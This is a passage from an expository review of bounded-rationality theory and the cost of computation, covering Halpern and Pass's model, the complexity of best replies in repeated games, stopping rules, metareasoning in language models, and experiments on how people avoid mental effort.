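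Halpern and Pass's first formula for the value of information lets the agent choose a new machine after learning the information, and does not count the computation needed to interpret it. If the hint about the safe arrives in a code that takes years to break, it still singles out the same combinations as the plain hint. The formula therefore gives both hints the same value, provided the agent's states contain no errors about the code. In their second formula, the agent has to choose a machine beforehand, and the machine receives the information as input. That machine would have to break the code, so the coded hint could be worth very little.

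### Choosing a machine also takes computing

An agent that compares machines has to work out what each is worth, which itself takes computing. It could first work out whether the comparison is worth making, but that also takes computing, and so on without end.

Halpern and Pass leave out this cost and the cost of working out the probabilities and utilities involved, as is common. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) groups their model with others that weigh better decisions against the cost of reaching them, and observes that such models generally start from a limitation on the agent.

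In a 1991 paper, *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, the economist Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, a modeller can represent the whole regress of choices as one choice in a larger problem. The modeller can then describe an agent facing the regress consistently, but this doesn't give a real agent a way to choose with little computation.

Halpern and Pass suggest another approach, which they had not yet worked out in detail. A player starts with a few machines that it understands well, and one of its options is to run a machine that "thinks". Thinking may produce new machines to choose from, or better estimates of what the existing ones do and how long they take. The player can stop and act once it believes its options are good enough, or go back to thinking later. At each point it chooses the best of the machines it currently knows.

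People often work this way. A chess player looks for a few promising lines of play and decides whether to look for more, rather than comparing every possible line. This approach doesn't end the regress, because the player still needs some idea of what more thinking would produce, and the computing used to choose between thinking and acting is still not counted. But choosing from a short list should take less computing than choosing among all possible programs.

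If computing probabilities also has a cost, an agent may have to act before settling on any. Halpern and Pass mention that the agent could start with a range of probabilities and judge each action by its worst case. For example, an agent may think its primality test has a 5 to 90 percent chance of finishing on time. Without a timer, the test is worth only 0.5 in the worst case, so the agent passes. If more thought raises the lower figure to 30 percent, the worst case becomes 3 and the agent runs the test.

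### How hard it can be to find the best reply

Finding a good machine can be much harder than running it. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, prove this for a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. The opponent is a known program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds. The player wants to know whether any sequence of moves can earn a total of at least k.

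Checking a proposed sequence is easy, since the player can simulate the opponent and add up the payoffs. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a sequence is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked against every such opponent would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof uses an opponent that has a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The opponent reads the player's first moves as values for these variables, with "cooperate" for true and "defect" for false. If the values make the formula true, the opponent cooperates in every later round, and the player can earn 5 a round by defecting. Otherwise the opponent defects in every later round, and the player can earn at most 1 a round. With 100 variables, the player has to find an opening that works among 2^100 possibilities,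 while the opponent only has to check the one the player chose.

Once the player has found the best sequence, it can store the moves and play them with almost no computing. Nearly all the computing goes into choosing the machine, which Halpern and Pass leave out of the cost.

Giving the player more computing power does not make the best reply easy to find if the opponent gets the same power. In an earlier short paper with the same title, Chen and Tang (2015) consider an opponent that can solve any NP-complete problem instantly. Finding the best reply to this opponent belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe is harder still. Each increase in the opponent's power moves the problem up another level of difficulty, much as each decision about how to decide raises another decision.

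If the opponent has limited memory instead of limited time, the player can find the best reply using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, although the search may take extremely long. Chen and colleagues also show that, if a widely held conjecture about memory is true, carrying out the best reply may require a machine larger than the opponent's by more than any constant factor.

These results concern the hardest opponents. The best reply to tit for tat, by contrast, is easy to find. The player cooperates until the last round and then defects.

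Limits on computing can also change which pairs of strategies are stable. Chen and colleagues describe a strategy for an endlessly repeated game. In the first round, the strategy lets its opponent choose between easy play with a modest payoff and a series of hard puzzles with a higher payoff. An opponent that cannot solve the puzzles in time does best to choose easy play, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. If the limit is relaxed enough for the opponent to solve the puzzles, it will switch to them and the equilibrium disappears.

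### Leaving the choice to a designer

A designer can stop the regress by choosing the program in advance, as with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, so that the agent runs it without comparing it to anything. The designer's work can be worthwhile because the steps saved add up over many runs. Suppose one input in a thousand is long, which makes D about 30 steps faster than A on average, and establishing this takes three million steps of analysis. After about 100,000 runs, D has saved as many steps as the analysis took.

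The designer faces a regress too, but may have more time and better computers than the agent. Evolution and trial and error can also select a program, as long as conditions do not change too quickly for it to stay useful.

### Limits in place of charges

Researchers can also limit the agent's machine and study how well it performs. Halpern and colleagues review such work on finite automata, beginning with a model by Andrea Wilson. In Wilson's model, an agent receives signals about whether the world is in a good or a bad state, and must act on its best guess at an unpredictable time. An agent with unlimited memory would use every signal. Wilson found that when the agent is likely to receive many signals, the best automaton with a fixed number of states ignores all but two kinds, the strongest signal that the world is good and the strongest signal that it is bad.

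The automaton's states form a line from "surely good" to "surely bad", and it rarely leaves either end. Suppose two automata have states numbered 0 to 4, with 0 for "surely good", and start in states 1 and 2. Early evidence that the world is good moves them to 0 and 1. When later evidence points the other way, the first is likely to stay at 0 while the second moves to 4, so they reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. (Halpern and colleagues accidentally swap the two final decisions.) A small utility penalty for reading each signal can produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether people are saving effort or have run out of memory.

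Halpern and colleagues also describe simple automata for a world that changes. In their example, a risky action earns 1 when the world is good and loses 1 when it is bad, while a safe action earns 0. In each round, the world switches between good and bad with probability 0.001. The agent gets a signal only after taking the risky action. One signal appears 40 percent of the time when the world is good and 10 percent when it is bad, and a second signal has these probabilities swapped. The automaton moves up one state after the first signal, moves down one after the second, and ignores the rest. In its lowest state, it usually takes the safe action but occasionally tries the risky one again.

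With five states, this automaton averages more than 0.4 per round. Even an agent that always knew whether the world was good could average only 0.5, because the world is good only half the time. With two states, the automaton still averages more than 0.15, while choosing at random averages 0.

Because of the limit, the automaton does not decide how much to compute. The researchers instead had to find a good design and tune how often it retries the risky action, and they could not determine the best automaton of a given size.

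A limit can also create a preference for speed if several tasks share it. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps for ten problems. A machine that takes 100 steps per problem solves all ten, while an equally accurate one that takes 250 solves only four. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) analyses the same effect in language models, which receive a shared budget of *tokens* (pieces of text, about the length of a short word) for a set of problems. Extra reasoning lowers the expected reward only if it leaves too few tokens for another answer, whereas a penalty per token would lower it even if tokens were left over.

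### Stopping when another step is not worth it

Instead of comparing whole programs, an agent can decide at each step whether to continue computing. Horvitz studied such rules for medical and other systems, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) sets out a one-step version, in which the agent continues as long as the expected improvement from one more unit of computing exceeds the cost of that unit.

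The one-step rule can make an agent stop far too early. In the earlier example, the agent guesses a hidden bit for a prize of 1, and each signal it uses is right 70 percent of the time and reduces its utility by 0.01. After one signal, the agent is right with probability 0.7. A second signal would not improve its guess, because it would either agree with the first or leave a tie. Under the one-step rule, the agent therefore stops after one signal, with an expected utility of 0.69.

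Two more signals together would have raised the chance of being right to 78.4 percent, for a utility penalty of only 0.02. An agent that always reads 11 signals does better still, with an expected utility of about 0.81. An agent that keeps reading until one answer leads by four signals does better than either. It reads about 9.3 signals on average, is right 96.7 percent of the time and has an expected utility of about 0.87. It does better than an agent that reads a fixed number because it stops early when the evidence is clear and continues when it is mixed.

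Finding that rule requires looking beyond the next step. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) describes 2012 work by Hay and colleagues that treats choosing computations as a decision problem of its own. Such a problem can be harder than the original one, which brings back the regress. The problem is manageable here because only the current lead matters, so the agent can follow the same rule at every step. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes a similar result by Hammar and colleagues. In their model of repeatedly revising an answer, the threshold for stopping doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

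A stepwise rule also requires an estimate of what more computing would add. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes measuring this for language models by randomly assigning token budgets and comparing how often the models answer correctly under each budget.

Developers can also train a language model to account for the computation it uses. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on Russell and Wefald's theory. The method scores each piece of written reasoning by how much it raises the model's log-probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for every token, and trains the model on the reasoning that scores above average for its question. In the 2025 version of the paper, a model with eight billion parameters reached 63.5 percent accuracy with an average of 146 tokens. The same model reached 61.9 percent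 with 215 tokens after training that rewarded only correct answers. On a separate set of exam questions, the penalty cut tokens by 28 percent, but accuracy was 36.4 percent instead of 40.2, a gap larger than the 2.4-point margin of error on each figure. Both versions of the model wrote reasoning that was about 36 percent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, so at this size the penalty shortened reasoning overall without making it more selective. Some developers vary the penalty. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training penalised tokens more heavily at lower effort settings, so that users can choose how much it reasons.

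## Whether people pay for an easier procedure with the same result

Most models of costly computing assume a cost and work out what follows from it. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure this cost in people by offering the same reward for tasks that take different amounts of mental work or by finding out how much pay people will give up for an easier task.

### An easy deck and a hard one

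In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) had 43 people choose between two on-screen decks of cards 500 times. Each card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, the participant said whether the number was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90 percent of the time in one deck and 10 percent of the time in the other, so people who used the second deck had to switch between the two questions more often, which slows people down. Neither deck offered a larger reward. On average, participants chose the deck with fewer switches 68 percent of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other.

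Participants might have had other reasons for choosing the easy deck. The researchers told them that the session would last an hour whatever they did, to remove any incentive to finish early. Fear of mistakes doesn't seem to explain the result, because 14 people had a higher error rate on the easy deck and still chose it 80 percent of the time. Another 12 said they had never noticed a difference between the decks but chose the easy one 71 percent of the time, so they were probably not trying to please the experimenters.

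Mental arithmetic gave a similar result. When 16 people could choose between subtraction problems with and without carrying a digit, they chose the ones without carrying 73 percent of the time. But those problems also took about 1.2 seconds each, compared with 2.0 for the others, so people may have chosen them to finish sooner.

Kool and colleagues tested this with a game in which the quicker route took more mental effort. Players won by either filling or clearing a board of 88 squares, four squares at a time. The colour of the pieces kept changing and determined which of two keys added them, so a player who switched from filling to clearing had to reverse their response to each colour. Sometimes the board jumped, say from nearly full to nearly empty, so that switching plans would win the game sooner. After such jumps, players stuck with the slower plan 43 percent of the time. At the start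 of a game, when they had no plan to abandon, they chose the slower one only 34 percent of the time.

These players seem to have given up speed to save mental effort, which suggests that running time is a poor measure of how demanding a computation is for a person. Habit could be part of the explanation, though. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that players may have kept pressing the same key for each colour because they had just been doing so.

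Later studies have also found that people prefer the easier option. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* (2019), 811 people chose the option with fewer switches 65 percent of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* (2024), which used a different pair of tasks, people chose the easier task on 87 percent of trials, and 92 percent of participants favoured it.

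The evidence is less clear about who avoids effort most. In one of Kool and colleagues' experiments, with 19 people, those who slowed down most when switching avoided switching most. But in the 2019 study, people with higher IQ scores avoided the harder option slightly more. They may have been quicker to notice which option was harder. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (2023) mentions some evidence that people who notice the difference avoid the harder option more.

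### The pay people give up

A choice between decks shows which task people prefer, but not how strongly. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured the strength of such a preference in money. Participants watched a series of letters and said whether each one matched the letter N places earlier, which is easy when N is 1 and hard when N is 4. After practising, they chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the easiest level for less. The researchers adjusted the smaller amount until the two offers were about equally attractive, and participants then had to carry out one of their choices for real pay.

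The 25 younger adults gave up an average of $1.02 to avoid the hardest level that both age groups priced, where N is 4. The 25 older adults, aged 63 to 88, gave up an average of $1.60. Letters appeared at the same pace at every level, so the harder task took no longer. Participants knew that their pay depended on maintaining their effort, not on their scores. The amount they gave up still rose with difficulty after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and response time, although this adjustment can't fully rule out that people disliked doing badly.

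In a second experiment, with 33 people, the harder task paid either $1 or $5. When N was 3, the $1 offer was worth 60 cents to participants on average and the $5 offer was worth $3.07, so the effort reduced the offers' value by 40 cents and $1.93. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that people don't subtract a fixed amount from the payoff. The result looks more like Fortnow and Santhanam's discounting, which shrinks a payoff by a proportion, than like Ben-Sasson and colleagues' model, which subtracts a fixed amount.

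These averages alone don't show whether the value each person puts on avoiding the harder task is fixed or grows with the offer, because nobody can give up more than the whole offer. Suppose four people in ten would refuse the harder task even for an extra $5, and the other six don't mind it. Each person could then put a fixed dollar value on avoiding the task, but the average loss would still be 40 cents on the $1 offer and $2 on the $5 offer, close to what the researchers found.

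### The price of each part of a rule

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (2020), the economist Ryan Oprea measured how much pay people wanted for following procedures much like the automata in Rubinstein's game. He asked 275 people, mostly undergraduates, to follow 14 rules for typing letters in response to random letters on a screen. One rule was to type x until b appeared and then type y forever. After trying every rule once, participants stated the lowest pay for which they would follow each one again in the next part of the experiment, instead of being paid $2 to type the same letter over and over.

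On average they wanted an extra $0.69 for the simplest of the 14 rules and $1.79 for the most expensive. Oprea estimated how much each feature of a rule added to this premium:

- Each extra state added about 24 cents.
- Each extra transition, meaning another event to watch for, added about 12 cents.
- A final state that the person never had to leave took off about 20 cents, since they could then stop watching the screen.
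- A rule that only required counting to three cost 49 cents less than its states and transitions implied.

Rubinstein's assumption that players prefer machines with fewer states therefore has some support. But his players consider the number of states only when choosing between machines with equal payoffs, while Oprea's participants were willing to give up money for an easier procedure.

Two of the rules always produced the same letters. The short one was to type x until b appeared, then y until a appeared, then start over. The long one went through the same cycle twice before starting over. The average premium was $1.00 for the short rule and $1.79 for the long one. Participants made mistakes about equally often with both, on 8 and 9 percent of attempts.

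A participant who noticed that the rules were equivalent could have followed the short one whenever the long one came up. That participant should have asked the same premium for both. Most evidently didn't notice, even after trying each rule. The players in Halpern and Pass's model know every machine and choose the best, but these participants would have paid to avoid a procedure that they could have shortened themselves.

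The long rule also took more time, an average of 73 seconds instead of 57. But the results were not statistically different in the later sessions, where none of the 159 participants could leave until everyone had finished. Slower participants didn't ask for noticeably more money either. Those who made at most one mistake across all 14 rules ranked the rules by price in almost the same order as participants overall, though their premiums were lower, at $0.71 for the short rule and $1.33 for the long one. So fear of mistakes may explain some of the overall premium, but not why people priced the two equivalent rules so differently.

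### Tiredness and the feeling of effort

These experiments control for lost time and mistakes better than for tiredness. If an hour of hard switching leaves someone worn out for the afternoon, they have an instrumental reason to avoid it, even when the length of the session is fixed.

It is also hard to separate effort from the risk of error. According to *More Effort, Less Fatigue* (2021), people consider short tasks with a high risk of error more effortful than easier tasks that last longer. The feeling of effort may therefore be partly a response to the chance of failing, even when failure costs no money. *Wagers for work* (2024) notes that researchers still don't know which parts of working memory and mental control people find most burdensome. Similarly, Bronnikov and Tsakas (2025) point out that economists have no agreed definition of complexity.

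The experiments are good evidence that people dislike something about mental work besides the time it takes and the pay they lose through mistakes, but they don't show that people dislike the computing steps themselves.

### People who choose the harder task

People also do crosswords and Sudoku for no reward. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht and colleagues call the tendency to seek effort in some cases and avoid it in others the "effort paradox". *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* (2021) tested this idea. Most participants strongly preferred the easy task, but some occasionally chose the hard one, especially when they could expect a larger reward.

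Choosing hard work for more money is consistent with monotone utility, because the reward rises with the effort. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* (2024) challenges monotone utility more directly. Its experiments took each person's skill into account and offered two levels of difficulty. When the levels were close together, participants were roughly indifferent overall, though some preferred the easier level and some the harder. Indifference fits a coarse cost, which ignores small differences in computing, but it contradicts strict monotonicity. A real preference for the harder level at the same reward contradicts both strict monotonicity and a coarse cost. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* (2023) links such preferences to the personality trait of seeking out and enjoying demanding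 thought.

Some people who seem to seek effort may just like a particular colour or side of the screen. In Kool and colleagues' first two experiments, 6 of 67 people chose the harder option more than about 63 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the options' look and position several times during a session, none of 37 people chose the harder option that often.

Westbrook's and Oprea's methods could not detect whether anyone liked effort, because they never let participants accept less money for a harder task. Just under 10 percent of Oprea's participants asked for no premium, and some of them may have enjoyed following the rules. If so, the average premiums overstate how much participants disliked the harder tasks on average.

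Monotone utility is thus a reasonable assumption for most people doing demanding, repetitive work, but not for everyone or every task. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that someone might find the easiest level of their memory task boring and prefer the next one up. Halpern and Pass's framework allows for such a person, but their theorems about secure protocols and the value of conversation assume monotone utility, so those theorems don't apply to that person.

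### Explaining biases by the cost of computing

Halpern and Pass argue that simple assumptions about the cost of computing explain several known biases, "at least at a qualitative level". They explain why people give extra weight to first impressions by supposing that people stop reading evidence when reading more isn't worth the effort.

This accounts for people who stop paying attention, but not for people who take in all the evidence and still give the later part less weight, because in the model every signal the agent reads counts equally. An experimenter could distinguish the two groups by testing whether people remember the later evidence.

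The same stopping rule can produce belief polarisation, in which two people given the same evidence end up further apart. Suppose two jurors each stop listening once one verdict is ahead by four pieces of evidence. The first starts with a lean towards guilt worth two pieces, and the second with an equal lean towards innocence. The trial presents two pieces of evidence for guilt, then four for innocence. The first juror is four ahead for guilt after two pieces and stops. The second is then level, hears the rest and ends up four ahead for innocence. The first juror would have ended up undecided after hearing everything. The explanation therefore depends on the order of the evidence and on people being free to stop.

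Oprea's experiment provides some independent support for Halpern and Pass's view that the status quo bias comes from the effort of changing. Among 42 people who had made almost no mistakes at the start, the premium they asked for following a rule fell by about 48 cents after they had followed it ten more times. If the letters in the rule changed but its structure stayed the same, the premium fell by only about 25 cents. A familiar procedure was therefore easier than an unfamiliar one of the same complexity. The experiment doesn't show that the effort of switching is large enough to keep anyone in an old health plan.

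Psychologists had found all three patterns before Halpern and Pass explained them, and a theorist who can choose the costs freely can explain almost anything. New predictions would test the theory better. For example, the agent that does best by reading 11 signals when the prize is 1 should read 31 when the prize is 10. If people stopped at the same point whatever the size of the prize, a fixed cost of reading could not explain why they stopped.

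### Showing players how many rounds remain

Halpern and Pass propose one new test of whether the cost of memory explains cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. Players would see a counter of the remaining rounds, so a player facing tit for tat could defect in the last round without having to remember anything. Cooperation should therefore fall, at least near the end.

Halpern and Pass proposed the test in 2014 but reported no results. A change in behaviour would not be conclusive, because a counter also reminds players that the game is about to end. Experimenters could check this by including games of only three rounds, in which hardly anyone needs help to keep count. If the counter had just as much effect in those games, saving memory would probably not be the reason.

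Oprea's results give some indirect evidence. By his estimates, always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat and the grim strategy are among the easiest strategies to carry out in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most of the studies he cites, these four and a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting make up more than three quarters of the strategies people use. Oprea made this comparison after the fact, and he notes that people may also choose simple strategies because they are unsure what their opponents will do. His participants also found counting easier than the number of states implied, which is a reason to doubt that keeping track of the round is very hard. But they only had to count to three, while a player in a fifty-round game has to count much further and also watch an opponent.
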